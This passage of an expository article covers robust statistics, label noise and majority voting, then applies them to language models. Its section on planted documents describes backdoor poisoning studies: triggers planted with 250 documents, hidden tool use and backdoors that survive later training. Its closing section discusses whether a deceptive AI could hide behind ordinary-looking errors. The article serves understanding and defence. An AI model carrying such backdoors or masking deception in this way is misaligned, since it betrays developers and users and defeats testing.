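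Earlier fast methods had errors that grew with √d. The coordinate-wise median, for example, takes the median of each measurement separately. If the outliers are too high in every measurement, each median is wrong by about 0.0127, the bias floor for 1 percent Huber contamination. Over 10,000 measurements, these errors combine to a distance of 0.0127 × √10,000 = 1.27, slightly worse than the plain average, which is off by 1. A median protects against outliers that are very far away, but these are only one standard deviation away in each measurement.

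The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data, does no better. It is the point where the pulls balance if every data point pulls with the same force. Together, the outliers pull with a force of 0.01. When the estimate has moved a distance t towards them, the good points together pull it back with a force of only about t/100, because most of each point's pull is sideways. The forces balance at t ≈ 1.

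John Tukey proposed a median that is central along every direction at once, and its error is of order ε in any dimension. Computing it is NP-hard in general, and known algorithms take time exponential in d. The table compares the methods at ε = 0.01, ignoring constant factors.

| Method | Error grows like | d = 100 | d = 10,000 | d = 1,000,000 | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, after discarding points that are too far out | ε√d | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | Short |
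| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | ε√d | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | Short |
| Filter | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Polynomial |
| Tukey's median | ε | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Exponential in d |

To reach this accuracy, the filter needs on the order of d/ε² points, which is 100 million in the gene example. The plain average needs about as many points to get within 0.01 of the true mean, even when all of them are clean.

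The filter depends on knowing how much the good points should vary. If the statistician knows only that their variance is at most 1 in every direction, the best achievable error is of order √ε, according to Diakonikolas and Kane. This is about 0.1 here, the same as for single readings.

The first version was also too cautious for real data. According to *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), a naive implementation often removed no outliers. The improved version handled hundreds of dimensions and, in one test, recovered a map of Europe from noisy data.

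### Adding bad points and removing good ones

With unlimited computing time, a statistician can reach an error of order ε whether the adversary only adds bad points or also removes good ones. Efficient algorithms appear to do worse when the adversary can do both.

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm whose error is of order ε when the adversary can only add points. It improves on the filter by checking several perpendicular directions at once. A good point may well be far out in one direction but is very unlikely to be far out in all of them. Methods that run in nearly linear time had only reached an error of ε√log(1/ε) when *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023) addressed the problem of reaching order ε at that speed.

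Removing good points lets the adversary cancel the variance that its bad points add. Suppose it wants to shift the average by 0.054 in some direction. If it can only add points, it has to put its 1 percent about 5.4 from the mean, which raises the variance in that direction to about 1.28. If it can replace points, it first removes the lowest 1 percent along that direction, which raises the average by 0.027 and lowers the variance by about 6 percent. It then puts the same number of points 2.7 above the mean, which raises the average by another 0.027 and brings the variance back to 1. The filter detects nothing, although the error is more than twice the floor of 0.025 for strong contamination at this rate.

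The data are now lopsided in that direction, so a test of skewness would reveal the change if the statistician knew which direction to test. Searching every direction takes a lot of computation. With 10,000 measurements per data point, the table of variances and covariances has about 50 million different entries. The corresponding table for skewness has about 170 billion, and the next one, for fourth moments, has over 400 trillion. The adversary can also arrange its changes so that several of these tables look normal.

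*Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) uses this idea to prove a limit on statistical query algorithms, which use only averages of functions over the data, not individual points. If the adversary can both add and remove points, no such algorithm can achieve an error below order ε√log(1/ε) in polynomial time. Most known methods, including the filter, can be written in this form, so the result is strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can do better. It does not rule out every efficient algorithm, because some, such as Gaussian elimination, cannot be written this way.

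### What the adversary gains by seeing the sample

The 2017 algorithm works even if the adversary sees the good points before adding its own, so the gap just described arises because the adversary can remove points, not because it can see them. Seeing the sample makes almost no difference to how much data the statistician needs to estimate a mean, but it makes a large difference for some other tasks.

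*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. A program counts the heads in 10,000 fair coin tosses and accepts if the count is a multiple of 100. An adversary may change up to 100 of the tosses. If it sees the tosses first, it can always make the program accept by changing at most 50. If it must choose its changes in advance, the count still varies randomly by about 50 either way, and the program accepts about 1 time in 100, about as often as with no adversary.

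The remedy is to collect more data than the program needs and use a random part of it. For example, the adversary inspects a million tosses and changes 10,000 of them, and the program then runs on 10,000 tosses picked at random from the million. The adversary can no longer control the count, because it doesn't know which tosses the program will use. The acceptance rate goes back to about 1 in 100.

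Blanc and Valiant prove in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* that this works for every algorithm and every standard type of corruption, if the larger sample is big enough. For an algorithm that uses n points, a sample of order n⁴ times a factor that depends on how many different values the adversary can give a point is enough. For n = 1,000, that is a trillion points even before multiplying by the factor, so the theorem settles a question of principle but is no guide to how much data to collect. It also applies only when the number of possible values is finite. They mention later work that found a task with infinitely many possible values where a statistician can succeed against an oblivious adversary but not against an adaptive one.

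Some increase in sample size is unavoidable even in simple cases. One of their examples is estimating how many different values a population contains when all of them are equally common. Counting repeats does this with relatively few draws. In 5,000 draws from 500,000 serial numbers, about 25 pairs will match. An adaptive adversary, which sees the draws and may delete 1 percent of them, can delete one from each pair, which makes the population look far larger than it is. An oblivious adversary doesn't know which numbers will repeat, so it can barely change the count. The number of draws needed rises from roughly the square root of the number of possible values against an oblivious adversary to roughly the full number of possible values against an adaptive one.

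Canonne and colleagues found a gap of this kind for mean testing, where the statistician only has to decide whether the true mean is zero or at least α away. On clean data, the test needs on the order of √d/α² points, while estimating the mean to within α needs on the order of d/α². With d = 10,000 and α = 0.01, that is a million points for the test and 100 million for the estimate.

The standard test for whether the true mean is zero uses the length of the sample average. In 10,000 dimensions, if the true mean is zero, the average of a million points has a length of about 0.1 and points in a random direction. A true mean of length 0.01 increases that length to about 0.1005. An adversary that sees the sample knows the average's direction and can produce the same increase by placing five bad points at distance 100 in that direction. If it can corrupt 1 percent of the sample, it has 10,000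 points to use. An oblivious adversary, which doesn't see the sample, has to guess the direction, and its guess is almost always nearly perpendicular to the average. It can still lengthen the average by lining up its own points, but this raises the variance, so a filter can find them.

If ε is just below α, the formulas for this example require about a million points against an oblivious adversary and 100 million against an adaptive one, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This increase from n to n^(4/3) removes the test's whole advantage over estimating the mean. It happens even if the adaptive adversary can only add points, so the harm here comes from seeing the sample.

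Hiding the data from the adversary probably helps only a statistician with unlimited computing time. Canonne and colleagues give a fast test that works against either adversary and needs 100 million points in this example. They also prove that a large class of efficient algorithms cannot succeed with substantially fewer, even under Huber contamination.

In other problems, seeing the sample helps the adversary very little. Blanc and colleagues show that statistical query algorithms withstand an adaptive adversary without changes, since averages over a large sample are predictable without seeing it. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* proves that when the task is to decide which of two known distributions produced the data, seeing the sample helps the adversary no more than a slightly larger ε would. For some pairs of distributions, though, a slightly larger ε greatly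 increases the amount of data needed.

### Outliers that occur by accident

Some outliers are genuine. Incomes, insurance claims and river floods have heavy tails, so very large values are rare but real. No adversary is involved, and the average approaches the true mean as data accumulate, but its chance of being far off in any one sample can be uncomfortably high. Suppose we know only that the standard deviation is σ, and we want an error bound for 10,000 readings that fails at most once in a million times. For the average, the best general bound is 10σ. Better estimators achieve about 0.04σ, up to a constant factor.

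*Heavy-tailed Estimation is Easier than Adversarial Contamination* (Cherapanamjeri and Lee, 2025) proves that any estimator that withstands chosen outliers also handles these accidental ones, provided it makes no random choices of its own. The proof uses the Hamming distance, here the number of points in which two samples differ. Suppose that for 90 percent of samples, which we can call safe, an estimator stays accurate after an adversary changes any 5 percent of the points. It is then accurate on every sample that differs from a safe one in at most 5 percent of its points. A general theorem about independent draws shows that almost all samples are that close to a safe one. With 10,000 points, the probability of drawing one that isn't is below one in 30 billion, so the estimator almost never fails on uncorrupted data, even though its original guarantee covered only 90 percent of samples.

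The converse is false, since success against accidental outliers doesn't by itself give any protection against chosen ones. Cherapanamjeri and Lee showed this with an estimator that is as good as possible on heavy-tailed data but breaks down under chosen contamination, though nobody would use it in practice. It measures how far the most extreme points spread and is designed to shift its answer by a matching amount. This amount stays small in a heavy-tailed sample, because points become steadily scarcer at greater distances, but an adversary can make it large by putting all its outliers at one great distance. To make the estimator safe, another procedure would first have to remove or neutralise nearly all the bad points, which is most of what a robust estimator does.

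### Why secrecy helps a sender more than a statistician

An adversary's ignorance helps a sender much more than it helps a statistician. When the adversary may flip 20 percent of the bits, a randomised encoder raises the achievable rate from at most 0.081 to 0.278, the full capacity for random flips. In robust statistics, the bias floor is of order ε in every dimension, and Diakonikolas and Kane point out that this holds even under Huber contamination, where the adversary has not seen any of the data.

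The sender can choose codewords that are far apart and pick one at random after the adversary has fixed its errors. A statistician has to accept the signals nature provides, and two objects of nearly equal weight give nearly the same distribution of readings. To make the objects indistinguishable, an adversary needs to know the two distributions, but not which readings will occur.

Random subsampling can't undo this, because every subsample comes from the same contaminated distribution. It removes only the advantage the adversary gained by seeing the particular sample. To lower the floor without reducing the share of bad data, the statistician has to change the measurement. The floor is a fixed fraction of the scatter of good readings, so a scale twice as precise halves it.

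## Wrong labels and poisoned training data

Random errors in a set of readings average out, but errors chosen by an adversary can leave a bias that more readings won't remove. The same difference appears when a computer learns a rule from labelled examples. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, illustrate the task with a customs officer who wants to recognise smugglers on sight. During training, the officer's colleagues search every traveller and report whether each one is a smuggler. The officer records this label with the traveller's visible features, then picks a rule from a list of candidates. The rule's error is the share of future travellers it misclassifies.

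### Random label flips

A search can produce a wrong label if the officer's colleagues overlook a hidden stash or find contraband that someone slipped into an innocent traveller's bag. Under random classification noise, each label is wrong with the same probability η, regardless of the traveller. Angluin and Laird proved that if η is below one half, the officer can reach any accuracy short of 100 percent by collecting enough examples and choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

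The correct rule disagrees with a label only when the label is wrong, which happens at rate η. A rule with error d disagrees with a label when either the rule or the label is wrong, but not both. That happens at rate

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η),

which is higher than η whenever η is below one half. If 40 percent of the labels are wrong, the correct rule disagrees with 40 percent of them, and a rule with an error of 1 percent disagrees with 40.2 percent. This gap stays the same as examples accumulate, while the sampling error shrinks, so the correct rule eventually stands out.

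The two rules differ on only 1 percent of travellers, and only those travellers' labels help the officer choose between them. Each of these labels matches the correct rule with probability 60 percent and the wrong rule otherwise. In 10,000 examples there are about 100 such labels, and the wrong rule matches more of them than the correct rule does about one time in 40. In 100,000 examples there are about 1,000, and this happens less than once in a billion times. The correct rule's lead averages 1 − 2η per label, and detecting a lead of that size takes a number of labels proportional to 1/(1 − 2η)². Random flips therefore multiply the data required by about 1.6 when η is 10 percent, 25 when η is 40 percent and 2,500 when η is 49 percent.

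The officer doesn't need to know η in advance, because the lowest disagreement rate among the candidates estimates it. Computing time can be a bigger problem. Angluin and Laird showed that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is NP-complete even when each candidate is a list of required features. Efficient methods still exist for many kinds of rule. Random flips shrink every correlation between a feature and the label by the same factor, 1 − 2η, so an algorithm that works from these correlations can scale them back up.

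### Flip rates that vary

If the flip rate differs between travellers, an average below one half does not guarantee that the officer will find the correct rule. In an example adapted from Angluin and Laird, all the travellers in a group are smugglers, and 10 percent arrive by sea and 90 percent by air. Searches miss 60 percent of the sea passengers and 48 percent of the air passengers. The correct rule, that all of them are smugglers, disagrees with 49.2 percent of the labels. The rule that only the air passengers are smugglers disagrees with 47.2 percent, so the officer will choose it, and collecting more data will make that choice more certain.

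Massart noise excludes this case. An adversary may set a different flip rate for each kind of traveller, but no rate may exceed a cap η below one half, and each label still flips at random. The true label therefore has a majority among travellers of every kind, and the correct rule leads by at least 1 − 2η per vote. The officer can still reach any desired accuracy, with about as much data as if every label flipped at the maximum rate.

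### Malicious and nasty noise

Leslie Valiant introduced the malicious noise model in 1985. Each training example is genuine with probability 1 − β. Otherwise, an adversary who knows the correct rule and the learning method supplies any example with any label. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), proved that no method can guarantee an error below ε once β reaches ε/(1 + ε).

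Suppose 1 percent of travellers arrive by private boat, and two candidate rules differ only in that one calls them all smugglers and the other calls them all innocent. In fact they are all smugglers, and 10,000 genuine examples include about 100 of them. The adversary adds an equal number of boat travellers labelled "innocent". If boat travellers were really innocent, it would add the same number labelled "smuggler", and the officer would see the same data. Whichever rule the officer picks, in one of these two situations it is wrong about every boat traveller, or 1 percent of all travellers.

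The adversary supplied 100 of the 10,100 examples, or 0.99 percent, which is ε/(1 + ε) for ε = 0.01. With ten times as many examples, the adversary would supply ten times as many forgeries, and the tie would remain. Random flips at the same rate would change only about one of the 100 boat labels.

No method can therefore guarantee 99 percent accuracy if an adversary chooses 1 percent of the examples. Kearns and Li also showed that, with enough data, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples works whenever β is below ε/4, so 99 percent accuracy is achievable if fewer than 0.25 percent of the examples are malicious.

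The limit can be far stricter if the training set contains only positive examples. Suppose the correct rule is a list of required features, drawn from 101 possible ones, and the learner sees only cases that satisfy it. For 99 percent accuracy, Kearns and Li's limit is 0.01 percent. The learner can tell that a feature is optional only by seeing examples without it, and for each optional feature, genuine examples of this kind may make up only one in 10,000. An adversary can make a required feature look optional too by forging examples without it at the same rate.

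Malicious noise is the learning counterpart of Huber contamination, because chance determines which examples the adversary can forge. Nasty noise, in which the adversary chooses the examples, corresponds to strong contamination. If 2 percent of travellers arrive by boat, about 200 of 10,000 training examples will be boat arrivals. The adversary relabels 100 of these, or 1 percent of the training set, and the officer again sees a tie. One percent of nasty noise can therefore cause an error of 2 percent.

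| Model | Which examples go wrong | What can change | Best guaranteed accuracy, 1 percent noise | Best guaranteed accuracy, 10 percent noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Chance decides, at one rate for all | The label | Any, with enough data | Any, with enough data |
| Massart noise | Chance decides, at rates the adversary sets below a cap | The label | Any, with enough data | Any, with enough data |
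| Malicious noise | Chance decides | The whole example | 98.99 percent | 88.9 percent |
| Nasty noise | The adversary decides | The whole example | 98 percent | 80 percent |

The figures for malicious and nasty noise follow from the optimal error rates, β/(1 − β) and 2β, quoted in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025). These rates apply to rules that always give the same answer about the same case. A rule that instead tossed a coin for each boat traveller would be wrong about only half of them.

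For algorithms that must run in a reasonable time, the gap between malicious and nasty noise can be much wider. The same paper proves that, if one-way functions exist, some tasks can be learned efficiently under malicious noise at some rate, but no efficient algorithm can reach 51 percent accuracy on them under nasty noise at a thousandth of that rate. These tasks are artificial, and the learner knows in advance how the examples are distributed. An efficient method that withstands malicious noise for every possible distribution can be adapted to withstand nasty noise at the same rate, with additional error about equal to that rate.

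### Planted documents

Large language models are first trained mostly on public web text, in a stage called pretraining, and anyone can publish text that might end up in the training data. An attacker could use such text to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent, which would be an impractical amount of text for the largest models.

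In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published tests that used a fixed number of planted documents instead (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They trained every size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents at random through the data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of data and number of planted documents.

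With 100 documents the backdoor did not work, but with 250 it worked at every model size. The team measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant visibly degraded text, and by the end of training the rise exceeded 200 at every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

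Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised data set, gave similar results. In one experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 planted examples brought the success rate above 80 percent, whether the data set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. In the formula Souly and colleagues fitted to these runs, a hundredfold increase in data raises the number required by only about five examples.

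The customs example suggests why the number of planted documents matters rather than their percentage. To create a tie over boat travellers, the adversary had to match the number of genuine ones. That number grows with the training set, so the adversary needed a fixed share. But if no genuine traveller arrives by submarine, a few forged examples are the officer's only evidence about submarines, whether the training set has 10,000 genuine examples or ten million. Similarly, if a trigger phrase never occurs in ordinary text, clean text does not contradict the planted documents, and adding more of it does not weaken their effect. The adversary needs only enough planted documents for the model to learn the association, and larger models tend to learn from fewer examples.

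Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean data alone slowly weakened the backdoor. But tests on ordinary inputs are unlikely to reveal it. One backdoored model scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks. Kearns and Li's limit does not rule out such a backdoor, because the limit concerns accuracy on naturally occurring cases. The trigger almost never appears in those cases, but whoever planted the backdoor can supply the trigger later.

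### Accidental noise in pretraining data

The share of bad data does matter when the corruption is random. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) compared language models trained on partly corrupted text with matching models trained on clean text. The corruption raised perplexity on clean text by a fraction of roughly Cεᵃ, where ε is the corrupted share, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. There is no threshold at which training suddenly fails. If the data set grows twentyfold while the number of corrupted documents stays fixed, ε falls to a twentieth of its earlier value. With C and a unchanged, the damage falls to a twentieth if a is 1, and to one four-hundredth if a is 2.

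A simple theory predicts that the exponent a is 2. In this theory, corruption moves the model's parameters away from their best values by a distance proportional to ε, and the error near a smooth minimum grows with the square of that distance. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues suggest that heavy-tailed data, in which rare examples carry much of the information, could explain this. They studied larger corrupted shares than backdoor experiments use, so applying their formula to a share as small as 0.00016 percent is an extrapolation.

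### How far the 250-document result extends

Anthropic cautions in its account of the study that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is much simpler than secretly copying data out of a system, and that the largest model tested was far smaller than the leading models. In the study's tests, later training on 50 to 100 examples of the correct behaviour also greatly reduced the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training brought it close to zero in an open model with 6.9 billion parameters.

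Research in 2026 supports the finding that the number of planted examples matters, but the number needed varies with the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant a hidden use of a software tool in a 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 planted examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Adding clean data did not protect the model, and it helped hide the backdoor by confining the behaviour to inputs with the trigger.

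Backdoors can also last longer than the 2025 tests suggested. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that harmful behaviour planted in pretraining can survive later training on clean data, more often in larger models. It sometimes survived even when the planted text made up only 0.0005 percent of the data.

An attacker first has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that an outsider would have to place text on 100,000 to a million web pages for 250 documents to get through the filters, and considers this feasible. But the order of events favours the developer. Anthropic notes that the attacker must choose the planted documents before the developer inspects the data and the trained model, and cannot change them in response.

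## Asking several times or asking several systems

A developer may be unable to find a planted backdoor by inspecting the training data or testing ordinary inputs, but can still ask the model an important question several times, or ask several models, and take the majority answer. This is threefold repetition again, applied to answers instead of bits. How much it helps depends on why some answers are wrong.

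### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the basic result about majority votes in 1785. Suppose voters choose between two answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, independently of the others. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is right increases and approaches 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares the votes to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

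Suppose 101 voters are each right 60 percent of the time. On average, 60.6 of them vote correctly, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer are right, which is about two standard deviations below the average and happens about 2 percent of the time. With 1,001 voters, the majority is wrong less than once in a billion votes.

If each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, then by the same calculation a majority vote of 101 voters is right about 2 percent of the time. Adding voters makes the more popular answer more likely to win, whether or not it is true.

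### Voters who err together

Real voters often make the same mistakes. Score each vote as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so that its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of being right. Let ρ be the correlation between any two voters' scores. The variance of the total is then the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρp(1 − p). Dividing by N² gives the variance of the share of correct votes:

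p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

N voters with correlation ρ produce the same variance as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters. At ρ = 0.2, a hundred voters are equivalent to 100/20.8, or about five, independent ones. As N grows, this equivalent number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

| Voters | Majority right if independent, p = 0.6 | Effective number, ρ = 0.05 | Effective number, ρ = 0.2 | Effective number, ρ = 0.5 |
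|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 25 | 85% | 11.4 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| 101 | 98% | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,001 | Nearly 100% | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number describes how widely the vote share scatters, but the majority's accuracy also depends on how the correlation arises. Suppose the difficulty of the cases varies smoothly, so that everyone's chance of being right rises and falls together around 60 percent. If ρ is 0.2 and the chances follow a beta distribution (a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1), a majority of 101 voters is right about 67 percent of the time, close to the 68 percent for five independent voters. Now suppose that all the voters copy the same newspaper in one case out of five, that the newspaper is right 60 percent of the time, and that they judge independently in the other cases. The correlation is again 0.2, but the majority is right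 about 90 percent of the time. Adding more voters can't raise this above 92 percent, because everyone copies a wrong answer in 8 percent of cases.

Votes cast by secret ballot can still be dependent, because common causes affect many voters at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even noise or heat in the room. Among cases with the same common causes, the votes may be independent. But some of those cases will be misleading, such as trials in which a lying witness seems honest. Most voters are then more likely to be wrong than right, and a larger jury is more likely to convict the wrong person. A very large jury is right only in the cases where a typical voter is more likely to be right than wrong. The encyclopedia therefore rejects Condorcet's conclusion that huge groups are infallible, but treats it as plausible that larger groups do better.

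### Independently written programs

Engineers have used the same idea to make software more reliable. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority output. If three versions each fail once in a thousand runs, and their failures are independent, two will fail on the same run only about three times in a million.

Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more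 tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already passed several million.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99 percent of the tests. But 1,255 tests had more than one failure, including two tests that eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, only about 127 tests would have had more than one failure. One Irvine program failed 97 tests, and one Virginia program failed 94 of the same tests. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same test.

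About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. In one case, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. Several programmers checked whether the angle at one point was zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. The specification was clear and the programmers had not copied from each other, but they made the same mistake in the same difficult part of the problem.

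Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result applied to one small problem and that most of the programmers were students with little professional experience. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict, not that it is useless. Some proponents of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

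The method was also expensive, because N versions cost about N times as much as one. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that programmers have begun to experiment with many versions again, now that language models write code cheaply. But it is harder to believe that these versions are independent, since one model may write them all.

### Wrong answers that language models share

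Language models learn from much of the same text, so we might expect them to share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They used the published answers of 71 models to about 14,000 questions with three wrong options each. Models that picked among the wrong options at random would agree one third of the time, but the average pair agreed about 60 percent of the time. On another set of about 12,000 questions, mostly with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed 42 percent of the time on average, compared with 13 percent by chance.

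This agreement rate differs from the ρ in the formula for the vote share because it leaves out how often two models miss the same question. It measures only how often they choose the same wrong answer when both miss it. Some of the agreement may come from the questions. If one wrong option is especially plausible, even models with nothing in common will choose it, just as the programmers all made mistakes with the same angle.

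Models also agreed more often when they came from the same company, shared an underlying architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models agreed more often too, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

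Shared errors also mislead anyone who uses one model to grade another. When both make the same mistake, the grader marks the wrong answer as correct. In Kim and colleagues' data, graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the grader's own company.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested majority voting in October. They gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5 percent correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. When models were wrong about a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

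The 15 models that Manrique and colleagues tested averaged about 75 percent accuracy, and the majority vote beat all but four of them. Someone who picked a model at random would therefore usually have done worse than the vote. Their conclusion that majority voting doesn't help holds only for someone who already knows which model is best. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority of 15 models with 75 percent accuracy would have been right about 98 percent of the time. The vote fell far short of that because the models shared errors.

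Doing better than a majority vote requires recognising when a minority is right. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, compared the models' reasoning instead of counting their answers. Their method merges the steps that several models share and finds the points where the reasoning diverges. At each point, another model judges which branch is better supported. On questions where the majority was wrong but at least one model was right, a majority vote scores zero by definition. Their method recovered the correct answer on 65 percent of these questions in a set of school mathematics problems and 82 percent in a set of competition problems. Over all questions, the average gain was only about three percentage points. The models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the method works only if the judge rates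 the correct reasoning higher.

### Asking one model many times

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Asking one model many times is like weighing an object many times on one scale. Repetition averages out random errors but leaves any bias in place.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this distinction to ask how AI systems will fail as they become more capable. A system might consistently pursue a goal its developers did not intend, or it might be a "hot mess" whose failures further no goal at all. They split the error on each task into two parts:

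error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues separated bias from variance by keeping each model fixed and sampling it at least 30 times per question, whereas statisticians usually imagine retraining the model on new data. On the multiple-choice tests, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt between samples. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if a model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures cancel on average.

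The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, all of which can reason at length before answering. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU) and real software problems (SWE-bench), for which the researchers recorded the hidden tests each attempt passed. They also used questions designed to reveal risky attitudes, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The open-ended versions of these questions had no correct answer to measure bias against, so the researchers measured only how much the answers varied.

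On every task, the errors became more inconsistent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This could be because harder questions need more reasoning. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median amount of reasoning. The answers with more reasoning were about as accurate as the others, but variance made up a larger share of their error.

The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose slightly. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Bias and variance both fell as these models grew, but bias fell faster, meaning that the models learned to aim for the minimum sooner than they learned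 to reach it reliably.

The same study collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities the model gave to the options, in groups of E answers. It compared ten groups of each size, up to E = 32. The variance fell in proportion to 1/E, as it does for the average of independent readings, and the bias did not change. Suppose a model's error consists of 4 units of squared bias and 6 of variance. Averaging 32 answers reduces the variance to about 0.2 units but leaves the squared bias at 4.

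Averaging is harder when the model takes actions instead of answering questions. A program can't send the same payment 32 times and average the results, as it could with 32 answers. Hägele and colleagues therefore describe averaging as impractical for many tasks with irreversible actions.

On some tasks, averaging a model's answers helps little because most of the error is the same in each answer. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested teams of up to 30 copies of the same model, using 13 open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. In one test, the models estimated quantities to the nearest power of ten. About 87 percent of the squared error came from biases shared by a model's answers to the same question. Even perfect averaging could remove only the other 13 percent, which would reduce the typical error by about 7 percent.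 The measured reduction was about 6 percent.

Voting has a similar limit. If a model gives the same answer to a question 60 percent of the time, a vote among 101 of its answers will almost always select that answer, whether it is right or wrong. As the number of answers grows, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that this share predicted the results to within half a percentage point on average. On school mathematics problems, a single answer was right 34 percent of the time and at least one of 30 was right 54 percent of the time, but voting was hardly more accurate than a single answer.

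When the models could see each other's answers and revise their own, accuracy on the same problems rose sharply, reaching 62 percent after two rounds of revision. But a model with one teammate gained as much as a model with 29, so most of the improvement probably came from a second chance to think, since the instructions had asked for an answer before any explanation.

### Inconsistent errors and deception

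Hägele and colleagues took their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their example is an AI meant to run a nuclear power plant that gets distracted by French poetry. Critics replied that the measurements provide little evidence about whether a capable system would deceive people.

They mainly object that error-incoherence is a ratio and so ignores how large the errors are. A system with almost no bias and slightly more variance would score close to 1 even if it hardly ever failed, while a broken program that always gives the same answer would score 0. Neither score shows what the system would do if it had something to gain from a false answer. A deceptive system might answer test questions as well as it could, and its few errors would then be ordinary, inconsistent mistakes.

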